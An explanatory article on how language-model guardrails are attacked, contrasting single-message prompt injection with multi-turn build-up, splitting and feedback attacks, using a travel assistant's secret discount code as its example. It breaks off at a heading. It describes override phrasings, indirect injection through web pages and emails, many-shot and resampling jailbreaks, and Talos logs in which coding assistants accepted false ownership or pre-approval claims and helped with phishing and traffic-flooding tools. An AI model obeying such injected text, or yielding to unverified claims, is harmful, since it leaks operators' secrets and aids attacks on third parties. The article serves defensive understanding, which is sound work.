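# Single-message prompt injection and multi-turn adaptive attacks on language model guardrails

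## Language model guardrails and what they protect

A large language model is a program that takes some text and produces words that plausibly come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models, and other businesses use them to build products that answer customers, search documents or operate other software. The company that trains a model, called the developer, forbids some content outright, such as help with building weapons. The business that runs a product on the model, called the operator, adds its own rules, such as requiring an assistant to discuss only holidays. A guardrail is any mechanism meant to keep the system within those rules, whether the developer trains it into the model or someone places it around the model.

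People try to get past guardrails in two broad ways. They may send a single message that tells or persuades the model to ignore its instructions, or they may draw out restricted information bit by bit over a series of messages, adapting each one to the model's last reply. Discussions of AI security often don't distinguish between the two, although a defence that stops one may do little against the other.

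### A travel company's discount code

Suppose a travel company runs a chat assistant on its website. The company has written a system prompt, which is text the operator places before the conversation to set the model's task and rules. The prompt describes the company's holidays, specifies a friendly tone, and contains a four-digit staff discount code with a rule never to reveal it. A careful engineer would probably keep the code out of the prompt, but the example is useful because success is easy to check, since only one of the 10,000 possible codes is right.

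An outsider who wants the code can send one message demanding it, perhaps while claiming to be a manager or announcing that the old rules no longer apply. The outsider can also ask a series of questions that look harmless individually, such as whether the code is somebody's birth year, whether any digit repeats, and whether new employees find it easy to remember. With these questions, the outsider doesn't request the code or tell the model to ignore anything, but each truthful answer rules out some of the 10,000 possible codes.

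### What the model reads

The company's engineers see the system prompt and a customer's message as separate fields in the request that the website sends to the model, but the model receives them as one sequence. Software first cuts all the text into tokens, then joins them end to end. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, defines tokens as atomic units such as a word or a piece of a word (OpenAI, 2025). *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens".

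Special tokens mark where each message begins and whether it comes from the operator, the user, the model, or a tool such as a web search. These markers are conventions that a model learns in training, and two models built from the same base can use different ones. The Hugging Face guide also describes how a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it if a programmer leaves out the marker that opens the model's reply.

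OpenAI's guide to the harmony response format, which its open-weight gpt-oss models use, gives an example in which a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. By the time the model writes its answer, its input is a single string containing a system message, the operator's instructions with a list of available tools, the user's question, the model's own reasoning, its call to a weather service and the data that came back. Web pages and documents that an assistant looks up are added in the same way. In the travel company's case, the secret, the rule that protects it, the attacker's words and a hotel's web page can therefore all end up in the same string.

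The markers only partly succeed in keeping these sources apart. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer a text's source from its style, so text in the style of a trusted source can pass for that source whatever its label.

The model also retains nothing from one turn to the next (a turn is one message to the model and the model's reply). Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the basic service is stateless, so the application sends the full conversation history with every new message. OpenAI's guide to conversation state likewise describes each request as independent. Both companies offer to store the conversation on their servers so the programmer doesn't have to resend it. The earlier text still goes into the model, though, and OpenAI bills all of it as input each time, stored or not.

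Some invented numbers show how this builds up. Say the travel company's system prompt runs to 300 tokens, a typical customer message to 40 and a typical reply to 150. The first request is 340 tokens long. Every later request adds the previous reply and a new message, 190 tokens together, so the tenth is 2,050 tokens long. The model has by then had the discount code in its input ten times, and the operator's text has gone from 88% of the input to about 15%. (Providers can cache their computations on the unchanged beginning of a conversation, which saves money, but each reply still depends on the whole.)

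The model's earlier replies are therefore part of its input. If the assistant conceded at the third turn that the code is not a birth year, that concession is in the input at the fourth turn, where it can influence both the model's next reply and the attacker's next question. OpenAI evidently considers this a hazard, since its Model Spec instructs models not to let their own previous messages influence how they interpret higher-ranking principles. Someone with direct access to the model can also write the earlier replies themselves. According to Anthropic's guide, previous assistant messages need not come from its model. A visitor using the chat box on a travel website normally cannot do this.

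The context window is the maximum number of tokens that a single request can use, including input, output and any reasoning. When a ChatGPT conversation becomes too long for the model to process, OpenAI's system shortens the history, prioritizing the newest and most relevant parts. The user may not know which parts were kept.

### Where a guardrail can sit

A guardrail can take any of four forms. The developer can train the model to decline certain requests, whatever text surrounds them. The developer can also teach it an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of instructions so that the model follows the operator's rule when a customer's message contradicts it. A separate program or a second model can check the input and stop a suspicious message before the main model acts on it. Such a checker can also screen the output, for instance by holding back any reply that contains the four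 digits of the code.

The model learns the ranking in training, so the first two places overlap. Both are tendencies of the model, and an attacker who finds the right words can overcome them within the conversation. Checks on input and output run outside the main model and can still work after an attack on that model succeeds, though they also make mistakes.

The travel company's rule against revealing the code is only a sentence in the system prompt. Unless the company adds a filter, the model follows the rule only because its developer trained it to follow operators' instructions and to prioritize them over a customer's.

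### Forbidden content and restricted information

Guardrails protect content that the developer forbids to everyone, such as instructions for making a bomb. They also protect information and actions that the operator restricts, such as a discount code, another customer's booking, or the power to issue a refund.

OpenAI's published rules distinguish between the two. The October 2025 Model Spec ranks root rules highest, and no message can lift them. OpenAI's own system instructions come next, followed by those of the "developer" (OpenAI's word for the business that builds on its model, here the operator), and then the user's. Guidelines rank below the user's instructions, and context alone can set them aside. Tool output and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants them some. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, gives an example from each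 end of the ranking. A hard boundary applies to a request for help making a bomb. A user who asks for a roasting should generally get one, although a lower-ranking policy discourages abuse. The rule about the discount code ranks between these two, because the travel company can remove it but a customer cannot.

This ranking is a statement of intent, and OpenAI writes in the same document that its production models do not yet fully reflect it. OpenAI has since revised the text, in August 2026 according to its *Model Release Notes* and again in late October according to Releasebot's aggregator page, *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

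It matters to both attackers and defenders whether a guardrail protects dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a bomb, or a secret in the prompt, such as a discount code. A model's knowledge of chemistry comes from its training and is spread through its parameters, so the developer can't simply delete it, whereas the operator can remove the code from the prompt. The rule against bomb recipes applies to everyone, but staff are allowed to have the code and customers are not, and a model that sees only text has little besides the user's word to tell them apart. The effect of a partial leak is also easier to measure for the code, since two correct digits reduce the candidates from 10,000 to 100, while it takes an expert to judge how dangerous half an answer about explosives is.

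### Prompt injection and jailbreak

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not authorise. It is direct if the user types it, and indirect if it arrives in a document, web page or tool result. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get a model to produce content that its developer's rules forbid.

A customer who tries to persuade the travel assistant to explain how to build a bomb is attempting a jailbreak. Ordering it to ignore its rules and print the discount code is direct prompt injection. If a hotel hides text in its web page telling assistants that read the page to recommend that hotel above all others, that is indirect prompt injection, and the customer is the victim.

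Simon Willison, the programmer who popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022, has long objected to people using it when they mean jailbreaking (Willison, 2024). The web note *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* (maxime.sh) reproduces his definitions. He defines prompt injection as an attack on an application that works because the application combines its developer's trusted prompt with untrusted input. If the application doesn't combine the two, the attack isn't prompt injection. He had in mind SQL injection, an old attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the site's software runs them. He defines jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters built into the model itself. The travel assistant meets his test for prompt injection because the company's software combines the system prompt with whatever a customer types.

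His usage has not prevailed, and vendors and the press often use "prompt injection" for both attacks. HiddenLayer's *Prompt injection attacks on LLMs*, from a security company, applies the term to any manipulation of a prompt that yields a response the attacker wants. It counts jailbreaks as prompt injection and uses a separate name, "prompt hijacking", for the attack Willison meant. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, also from a vendor, partly blames vendors whose product pages promise protection from prompt injection without specifying which attacks they cover. It adds that two widely used references, OWASP's list of the top risks for language model applications and MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, both class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. This grouping has some logic, since both attacks work through crafted input. But a travel company could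 buy a filter that its maker tested only on requests for dangerous content, and learn very little about whether its discount code is safe.

The series of harmless-looking questions about the code fits neither term well, because the questions do not instruct the model to do anything unauthorised and no developer forbids talk of birth years and repeated digits. It is a "multi-turn attack", meaning an attack spread over several turns of one conversation. This term describes only the form of an attack, and people also use multi-turn attacks for jailbreaks.

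### Attack success rate and false positive rate

Researchers measure how well an attack works by its attack success rate, the share of attacks that reach their goal within a stated budget, according to a stated judge. If testers send the travel assistant 200 messages that demand the code and 12 of the replies contain it, the rate is 6%.

The budget is the number of messages or tries an attacker gets before the testers count a failure. Suppose those 200 messages came from 20 testers with ten tries each, and the 12 successes belonged to nine of them. The attack success rate is 6% counted by message and 45% counted by tester, and both figures are correct. The judge is the person or program that decides whether an attack has worked. Models sometimes make things up. If five of the 12 replies contained an invented number, a judge that looks for any four digits would report a rate of 6% per message,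 while one that compares the replies with the real code would report 3.5%.

Some developers instead report the share of attacks that failed. By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had expanded its prompt injection tests to around 600 scenarios, some of which hid hostile text in what the model saw on screen. Willison reported that in the computer use tests, the model resisted 71% of attacks without additional safeguards and 89% with them, so the attack success rates were 29% and 11%. He thought one in ten was still really bad, and remarked that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security. Anthropic has released several stronger models since, so these figures mainly illustrate the measure.

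An assistant that blocks every message never leaks anything, so a low attack success rate is not enough to show that a filter works well. The false positive rate, the share of harmless messages that the filter wrongly flags, is also needed. For example, if the travel company blocks any message containing the word "code", it also blocks customers asking about booking codes and airport codes. If the filter stops 400 of 10,000 harmless messages in a day, its false positive rate is 4%. Most flagged messages can be harmless even when the rate seems tolerable. If attackers send 20 messages that day and the filter catches 18, it flags 418 messages in all, about 96% of them from people with ordinary questions about their holiday.

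## Overriding a model's instructions with a single message

A single-message override is an attack in which one message, with no setup in earlier turns, tells or persuades the model to set aside its instructions. It works by changing which instruction the model treats as binding. A customer who only asks the travel assistant for the staff discount code has not attempted an override, because the request does not try to change the operator's rule. If the assistant gives out the code anyway, the rule was a weak guardrail. A customer who asks for the code and adds that head office withdrew the rule this morning has attempted an override. Sending the second message in ten new conversations counts as ten separate attempts at a single-message override.

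### From GPT-3 to Bing Chat

In September 2022 Riley Goodside, a data scientist, posted examples on Twitter of a trick that worked on GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model. His prompt asked for a translation from English into French, but the English text was an order to ignore those directions and output a taunt. GPT-3 output the taunt. It did so again after Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain directions designed to trick the model, and that it must not follow them.

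*Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" and explained why the attack was a serious problem. Businesses were building products on GPT-3 by combining their own instructions with whatever a customer typed, so any customer could do what Goodside had done. Willison also found that a similar message could extract the instructions. In his test, GPT-3 returned a copy of its prompt with the second half translated into Spanish, following part of the attacker's instruction and part of the original one. Within days, Twitter users got a recruitment startup's bot that replied to tweets about remote work to reveal its instructions, which were to be positive about remote work and to write as "we".

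Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, measured how often such messages succeeded at two kinds of attack. In goal hijacking, the attacker makes the model print text of the attacker's choosing. In prompt leaking, the attacker obtains the operator's instructions. They tested both on 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of example applications. Hijacking worked 58.6% of the time on the newest version of GPT-3 they tested, or 70% if the text to be printed was harmless. Leaking worked at most 23.6% of the time. On four other versions, hijacking worked only 14% to 31% of the time, so the most capable version was also the easiest to hijack. One plausible reason is that a model that follows instructions better also follows an attacker's better. OpenAI has since replaced these models, and the trend later reversed.

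Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023, and Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, soon got it to print its own rules. According to The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"*, the rules gave the chatbot's codename as Sydney, and at least 30 other rules covered matters such as forbidden topics. One rule, which Willison (2023) reproduced, told the chatbot to decline any request for its rules because they were "confidential and permanent". Liu got further details by telling the model it was in "developer override mode". The Decoder cautioned that the model might have invented all of this, but Microsoft then confirmed to reporters that the rules were real, calling them "part of an evolving list of controls" (quoted in BGR). Fortune (2023) carried a second statement, that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature Microsoft had begun testing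 in India in late 2020.

All of these attackers typed their messages themselves. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointed out that an attacker doesn't need access to the chat. Bing Chat could read the page the user had open in Microsoft's browser, and they found that instructions on the page affected the model even when the user couldn't see them. The same text could reach a model through search results, an email that an assistant processes, or a passage that a user copies from the attacker's site and pastes into a chat. They called this indirect prompt injection and compared processing text from such sources to running arbitrary code.

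### Why one message can be enough

The model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens, so no separate component marks the customer's text as data rather than instructions. The model uses the same computation to process an instruction in the system prompt and one in a hotel review.

Language models learn to follow instructions through training. A model trained only on raw text continues the text it is given. To make it useful, developers train it further on requests paired with replies that carry them out, and the model learns that obedient replies tend to follow text that looks like an instruction. To learn to follow only instructions from the right source, it also needs examples in which an instruction appears in the wrong place and the correct reply does not follow it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that early models, trained without such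 examples, often followed instructions that someone had planted in a Wikipedia article.

When the model writes its reply, the operator's rule and the attacker's message both influence its predictions. Which one it follows depends on cues it has learned, such as a sentence's position, its tone, and the role markers around it.

Ye and colleagues tested how much those markers matter. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers for five different roles and trained a simple classifier to recognise the role from the model's internal activity. Because the words were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening, with everything, including the model's own reasoning, placed inside user markers. The classifier assigned the reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning and a 2% probability of being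 user text, so the style of the text had outweighed its label. That example used one small model, gpt-oss-20b, but the researchers also ran 1,000 attempts to make agents (models that act through tools) send out secret data. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion of roles was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

### The comparison with SQL injection

SQL injection, the attack that gave prompt injection its name, works when a website pastes what a visitor types, such as a username, into a command to its database. Programmers can reliably prevent it with a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the username and supplies the username separately, so the database never interprets the username as a command.

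In 2022 Willison hoped for something similar, with one slot for instructions and another for data. A version of GPT-3 with two such slots already existed, but a reader pointed out that it still followed instructions in the data slot. By April 2023 Willison had added a note to his post that the idea looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement on the models of the time. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), he had written that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

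In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government body that advises on cyber threats, went further and called the comparison with SQL injection dangerous. David C, its technical director for platforms research, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a parameterised query enforces a difference that already exists in a database, between instructions the engine carries out and data it stores or uses in a query. A language model has no such difference to enforce, since it only predicts the next token from the text so far. He gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an order to approve it. Marking the CV as data, or training the model to give it less weight, tries to add a distinction that the model doesn't inherently make. He concludes that prompt injection may never have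 a complete remedy of the kind SQL injection has, and that security teams need to manage it as a lasting risk that no product can fully remove.

Prompt injection gets in the same way as SQL injection. A program combines trusted and untrusted text, and an outsider's data ends up acting as an instruction. The remedy for SQL injection doesn't carry over, and the missing parser is only part of the reason. A database can safely store a username that reads like a command because it has no need to understand it. A model has to read a text to translate it, and a good summary of a page that contains an order may have to mention the order. Even a perfectly labelled data slot would therefore contain text whose meaning is supposed to affect the reply.

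David C's premise is slightly too strong, because models do learn some distinction between sources. When the gardening conversation had its correct markers, the classifier that Ye and colleagues built easily told the model's reasoning apart from the user's words, and plain injections now fail most of the time. But this distinction is statistical, while a parameterised query works for every username. If an override succeeds in 2% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker with 100 attempts has about an 87% chance of at least one success. A defence that stopped only 98% of SQL injections would be considered a failure, so his conclusion still holds.

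He suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a security term for a program with special privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using them. Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he considers a language model inherently confusable, and advises against using one where an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk. OpenAI instead compares prompt injection to scams and social engineering, which means manipulating people into breaking security rules. It also wrote, in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2025), that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". The Decoder called OpenAI's comparison misleading, and reported that the company admitted deterministic guarantees against the attack are "challenging".

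### What an override changes

The travel company's rule protects the code only while the model treats the user as a customer, its task as helping with holidays, and the rule as having no exceptions. An override can change how the model treats any of the three.

Some messages seem to come from someone other than an ordinary user. Liu did this to Bing Chat when he invoked a developer mode, and a customer does it by writing in the format of a system prompt or posing as the travel company's engineer. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, defines prompt injection as camouflaging user input as system-level instructions, and jailbreaking as disguising a malicious request as a benign one. Its definition of prompt injection fits Liu's second step well but fits Goodside's examples poorly, because he didn't pretend to be anyone and only put a different order in the text to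 be translated.

Goodside's messages changed GPT-3's task from translating to printing what the messages specified, which Perez and Ribeiro call goal hijacking. Early jailbreaks often changed the task to playing a part, by describing a hypothetical scenario in which the chatbot had no restrictions.

A message can also claim that permission exists, without changing the speaker or the task, for example by saying that a rule has expired or that the customer has clearance. OpenAI describes a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that relied heavily on such a claim. Outside researchers wrote an email that looked like routine correspondence about a company restructuring and stated that the recipient's AI assistant had authorisation to retrieve an employee's details and submit them to an outside address. When the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails for information about a new employee process, the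 attack worked 50% of the time. The email combined two of these forms, because it also added steps to the user's task and gave them a plausible business purpose.

### Cases at the edge of the definition

A customer might write only that she manages the Leeds office and would like the staff code. A filter that looks for commands to ignore instructions would let her message through, because it contains none. (David C warns against relying on lists of known phrases, since an attacker can reword an attack endlessly.) If the system prompt forbids giving the code to anyone in the chat, her message is still an override, because her claim can only work by leading the model to treat the rule as lifted. If the prompt allows staff to have the code, the same message overrides nothing, and a model that gives her the code has correctly applied the operator's rule to a false claim. The mistake in that case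 was letting the model decide who counts as staff, and the company can correct it by checking identity through a login.

In another case, a customer asks the assistant to summarise a hotel page that tells assistants to recommend that hotel above all others. The hotel takes no part in the conversation, but its page still counts as a single-message override if "message" covers any text that enters the model's input in one piece. There is good reason to define it that way, since the model receives the page and the customer's request in the same sequence of tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves the term "prompt injection" for attacks by a third party, so an override typed by the customer would need another name.

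An override occurs only when the model follows an order on the hotel's page instead of describing it. Hotel pages contain many ordinary instructions, such as how to collect a key after midnight, and a good summary reports them. Greshake and colleagues also describe a staged version, in which a short hidden instruction directs the model to fetch a longer one from somewhere else. That attack needs two pieces of text, so it falls outside the definition even though nobody exchanges a series of messages with the model.

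The hardest case is a message that gives the model a new task without contradicting the old one. For example, a customer might ask the model to correct the spelling in text that includes the system prompt. The customer hasn't mentioned the code or disputed the rule, but doing the task faithfully would reproduce both. Perez and Ribeiro found in 2022 that presenting a request for the prompt as a spelling check raised its success rate from 2.9% to as much as 23.6%, although their messages also told the model to ignore its original task.

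An observer who sees only the replies usually can't tell whether such a message displaced the rule or the model merely failed to apply it, and one can object that a rule the model failed to apply hasn't been overridden. A practical test is to also ask for the code directly. If the assistant refuses the direct request but releases the code during the clerical job, the message changed which instruction governed the reply, and it is reasonable to call it an override. If the assistant also releases the code when asked directly, there was nothing for the message to override.

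### Plain overrides on current models

An undisguised order to ignore previous instructions now rarely works on the strongest models. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that models had become less vulnerable to such orders as they became smarter, and that the most effective real-world attacks it saw increasingly resembled social engineering. It also said that most of the attempts it knew of to extract secrets from ChatGPT conversations failed because the model refused. OpenAI was describing its own product and gave no overall figures, but independent measurements are consistent with its account.

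Ye and colleagues gave an agent a web page to summarise and access to a file of secrets. The page contained a hidden command, written as if it came from the user, to send the file to an outside server. Across 100 attacks, the success rate was between 0% and 2% for every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it was 26%. When the hidden text also imitated the models' reasoning, the rate rose to between 56% and 70%. The models date from 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones.

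The low rates on plain commands have two possible explanations. A model might ignore a command because it recognises that the command came from a web page, in which case it should ignore commands in any wording. Or it might refuse because it recognises a familiar type of attack from its training, such as a demand for a file of passwords. Ye and colleagues argue that current defences mostly work in the second way, which would leave them weak against unfamiliar forms of attack. Their results support this, although a low rate on standard attacks is compatible with either explanation.

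An override can also take a form that the filters around a model don't recognise. In August 2026, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) and Townsend's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) reported that encrypted instructions that filters could not read had got through the guardrails of xAI's Grok and Google's Gemini.

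## Reaching restricted information through a sequence of messages

An attacker doesn't need to hide an override instruction from a filter if none of the messages contains one. The outsider's questions about birth years and repeated digits never dispute the operator's rule, and anyone who judges them one at a time will find little wrong with them.

A conversation like this is a multi-turn attack, for which Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing such attacks, give a compact notation. At turn t the attacker sends a message qₜ, and the model M produces the reply

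rₜ = M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁)

where the vertical bar means "given" and Hₜ₋₁ is the history, that is, every earlier message paired with its reply. Once the model has answered, the new pair joins the history. At the first turn the history is empty, and the formula describes a single message. By the fourth turn it holds three questions and answers about the discount code. The attacker sees only the replies, and has no access to the system prompt, the model's parameters or any filter.

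The notation also allows a judge to assess an attack's success from either the latest reply alone or the whole history. If the model replies that no digit in the code repeats, that would not ordinarily count as leaking the code. A judge who reads one reply at a time would therefore record a failed attack at every turn, even if the replies together left only one possible code.

Zhang and colleagues call an attack offline if the attacker writes the messages in advance, and online if the attacker writes them during the conversation. Only online attacks adapt to the model's replies, so a multi-turn attack is not necessarily adaptive.

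A series of messages can achieve what one message cannot in three ways, which often occur together but depend on different things.

### Build-up

In build-up, the model's earlier replies make the next step look consistent with what it has already done. The attacker might first ask the travel assistant how staff discounts work, then ask about the code's format and how the company chooses it, and only then ask about the digits. By that point the input contains several replies in which the model discussed the code without objecting, so another answer about it is a plausible continuation. If the attacker opened with the question about the digits, the input would contain only that question and the rule against answering it.

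*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes Crescendo, an early named multi-turn attack. It starts with an innocuous topic and uses the model's own answers to lead it gradually towards content it would otherwise refuse.

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, looked for this effect in a model's internal activity. They trained a classifier to use that activity to tell harmful replies from benign ones, with 2,400 single-turn examples of each. It was over 99% accurate on new single-turn examples. They then took the final, harmful replies from five successful Crescendo conversations and fed each one back to the model with increasing amounts of the preceding conversation. The reply's wording stayed the same, but the share of its words that the classifier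 labelled harmful tended to fall as the history grew, usually most sharply with the first added turn. The share rose again when the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same content.

Two further tests complicate the idea that the model is staying consistent with its own earlier replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues first hid those replies from the model. In some conversations the final reply then looked more harmful, but in others little changed, and they suspect that in the latter the user's harmless-looking messages had most of the effect. They also pasted the entire conversation into one user message, without the markers that identify the model's turns, and got nearly identical results. This agrees with what Ye and colleagues found about role markers.

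The evidence covers only one attack and two versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, and the classifier may have detected differences between long conversations and single requests other than harmfulness. The safer conclusion is that a defence trained on single requests may not recognise the same content at the end of a conversation. One of the two versions had extra training, called circuit breakers, meant to interrupt harmful output. In earlier tests, that training had cut the success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8% on average. Automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded 54.2% of the time against this version, compared with 64.2% against the ordinary one. However, they had up to ten turns and ten chances to backtrack after a refusal, so comparing them with the single-turn attacks doesn't separate the effect of conversation from the effect of extra tries.

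### Feedback

Attackers can learn from refusals. If the travel assistant replies that it can give the code only to staff, the attacker learns that the assistant has a code, that the rule has an exception, and which claim to make next. A bare "I can't help with that" reveals less, but it still shows that the last wording failed. Bare refusals also leave honest customers not knowing what they did wrong or where else to ask.

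Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an attacker who learned from a refusal in this way. A hacker whom Google links to China asked Gemini to identify vulnerabilities on a compromised system, and Gemini refused. The hacker then said the work was part of a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking competition, and Gemini returned information that could help exploit the system. The hacker later used the same pretext in requests about phishing and other attacks. Google says it has since strengthened the model and the classifiers around it.

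The second request in that exchange was an override that claimed permission. The hacker arrived at it through feedback, and an attack over many turns can contain several overrides, each correcting the last.

An attacker can use what they learned from a refusal even when it is no longer in the model's context, and removing it can help the attacker. In the tests for *PsychoPass* (2026), a study of how adversarial conversations develop, the simulated attacker could backtrack up to twice to get around a refusal without restarting the dialogue. After the attacker backtracks, the model continues from the earlier history, but the attacker still knows what the model refused and why. Chat products that let users edit an earlier message offer much the same opportunity.

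### Splitting

Splitting divides a forbidden request into parts that each look permissible, so no single message reveals its purpose. The questions about birth years and repeated digits are an example. The outsider combines the answers outside the conversation, and how much they reveal together can be measured with information theory. An attacker can also split a request for forbidden content, if they know enough to see which parts are needed and how they fit together.

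Changing the order of the messages helps to distinguish splitting from build-up. The questions about the code work equally well in any order, or in five separate conversations, because the attacker puts the answers together. An attack that relies on build-up would fail if the last message came first. An attack uses feedback if the attacker's messages depend on the model's replies. An attacker who chooses each question about the code based on the previous answer is therefore using both splitting and feedback.

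*Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), an overview of attack testing, notes that models that keep little or no conversation history are inherently more resistant to Crescendo. But erasing the history would not protect against the questions about birth years and repeated digits, and it would remove the earlier messages that a conversation-level monitor needs to detect the pattern.

### Three questions for classifying an attack

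Attacks that people call "multi-turn" often differ in how many turns an attempt takes, how many attempts the attacker makes, and whether the attacker learns from the replies, because the term is often used for any persistent attack. Three yes-or-no questions distinguish most cases. In the table, "remembers" means the model's input includes text from earlier turns. The company running the service may also keep logs that are never included in that input.

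| Attack | More than one turn in an attempt? | Adapted to replies? | Defender remembers earlier turns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message override | No | No | No, there are none |
| One long message containing a fabricated dialogue | No | No | No, there are none |
| The same request resampled many times | No | No | No |
| A request reworded after each refusal, always in a new conversation | No | Yes | No |
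| A fixed script of several turns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adaptive rounds against a model that forgets | Yes | Yes | No |
| Build-up steered by the model's replies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Instructions saved in persistent memory | Yes, across conversations | No | Yes, the saved text |

The fabricated dialogue is the attack most likely to be misclassified. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports that a single message containing many invented exchanges, up to 256 in its tests, in which an assistant complies with harmful requests can lead a model to answer a harmful request at the end. This imitates the history of a multi-turn attack, but it is a single-message attack because none of the replies are real. A filter can therefore catch the whole attack by reading one message. Anthropic found that extra training only raised the number of invented exchanges the attack needed, while classifying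 and modifying the message before the model read it cut the success rate in one case from 61% to 2%. The demonstration used Claude 2.0, which Anthropic has since replaced, but *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the relationship between the number of examples and the attack's effect in a later open model, Llama 3.1 8B.

Resampling works because models normally choose their words with some randomness, so an identical request can fail 50 times and succeed on the next try. The attacker has then made 51 one-turn attempts, and no reply has influenced a later message. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks quickly as N grows. The average of this chance over many requests shrinks more slowly, because some requests are much harder than others. Suppose one request succeeds half the time and another once in a thousand.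 After 20 attempts at each, the first has almost certainly succeeded and the second probably has not, so the average chance that all 20 attempts fail is still about 49%.

This slower pattern appears in measurements of a closely related attack that makes small random changes to the request on each attempt. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) fitted the pattern with a power law for several leading models of the time, but Llama 3 8B was an exception. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) drew 10,000 variants of each request. It found that in any finite set of requests, the hardest one eventually accounts for the remaining failures, and the decline then becomes exponential.

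A fixed script can use build-up and splitting but not feedback. If the travel assistant refuses at the second turn, the third message arrives anyway, perhaps referring to an answer the assistant never gave. Zhang and colleagues separate this case from online attacks so that a well-planned sequence doesn't get credit for reacting well, or the reverse. (They also found that measured success depends heavily on how many turns and retries the attacker gets.)

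Suppose the travel company saves money by sending only the newest message to the model. The customer still sees one continuous chat, but the model answers each question as if it were the first. The attacker can no longer use build-up, but can still learn from refusals and collect answers about the digits. Attackers can also create this condition by opening a new session for each part of the task, even if the model normally receives earlier messages. The attack is then no longer multi-turn under the strict definition, because it spans several conversations, but the row in the table stays the same.

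Some assistants have persistent memory, in the form of saved notes or instruction files that the software loads into every new conversation. A user who stores a claim of authorisation there only has to make the override once, because it is present at the start of every later session, much like a system prompt written by the attacker. Someone who examined only a later session would see an ordinary request and a model that seemed unusually willing to carry it out.

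### What attackers' own logs contain

Most of what researchers know about multi-turn attacks comes from attacks they ran themselves. In August 2026, Talos, the security research group at the networking company Cisco, published an analysis of attacks that took place outside research. Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor record the user's prompts on the machine that runs them, and Talos had collected many of these logs from people who were using the tools for crime or legally doubtful hacking.

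Talos found that users relied on simple methods rather than sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks. Many claimed to own the system they were attacking, and the model accepted the claim. Others described the work as a capture-the-flag exercise or a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report vulnerabilities. Some split risky work across several sessions and files, building each component separately. One fraudster wrote a claim of authorisation into the assistant's persistent memory, stating that all targets were pre-approved and instructing the assistant to act without ethical refusals.

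One set of logs shows how a model's objections can give a user feedback. The user was running a bulk email operation, built to handle tens of millions of records, that sent messages about an "account update". The model objected that the recipients had never signed up and called the messages "phishing-adjacent". The user argued about the law, and the model conceded a general point but kept its main objection. The user then claimed that the addresses belonged to former members of his own site. This claim directly addressed the objection, and the model reversed its assessment. It also offered its own innocent explanation for the dataset names, which other material in the logs contradicted.

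Another user, who was building a tool to overwhelm websites with traffic, said at first that he was testing the defences of his home network, and the model wrote the basic tool. It objected repeatedly once later messages made the real use clearer, but by then the user already had the tool. A guardrail that detects the user's purpose late in a conversation cannot take back what the model has already supplied.

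The most systematic splitting was in Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran attacks without human supervision. Its operators divided each campaign among more than a dozen agents with separate roles and gave none of them the full objective. They also favoured neutral words over openly offensive ones. Talos found little or no sign that any model resisted, which it attributes to guardrails evaluating each request on its own.

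Some refusals in the logs held. One model refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation, and others required proof that a bug bounty existed. After a refusal, one user switched to a model without such restrictions, which completed the task. Talos's overall verdict that guardrails gave little protection is fair for the cases it describes, but the guardrails were more inconsistent than uniformly weak. In some conversations a short claim to own the site or server was enough, while in others the model required proof of authorisation. This is difficult partly because legitimate security testers make the same claims truthfully, and a model cannot check them.

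### The November 2025 espionage campaign

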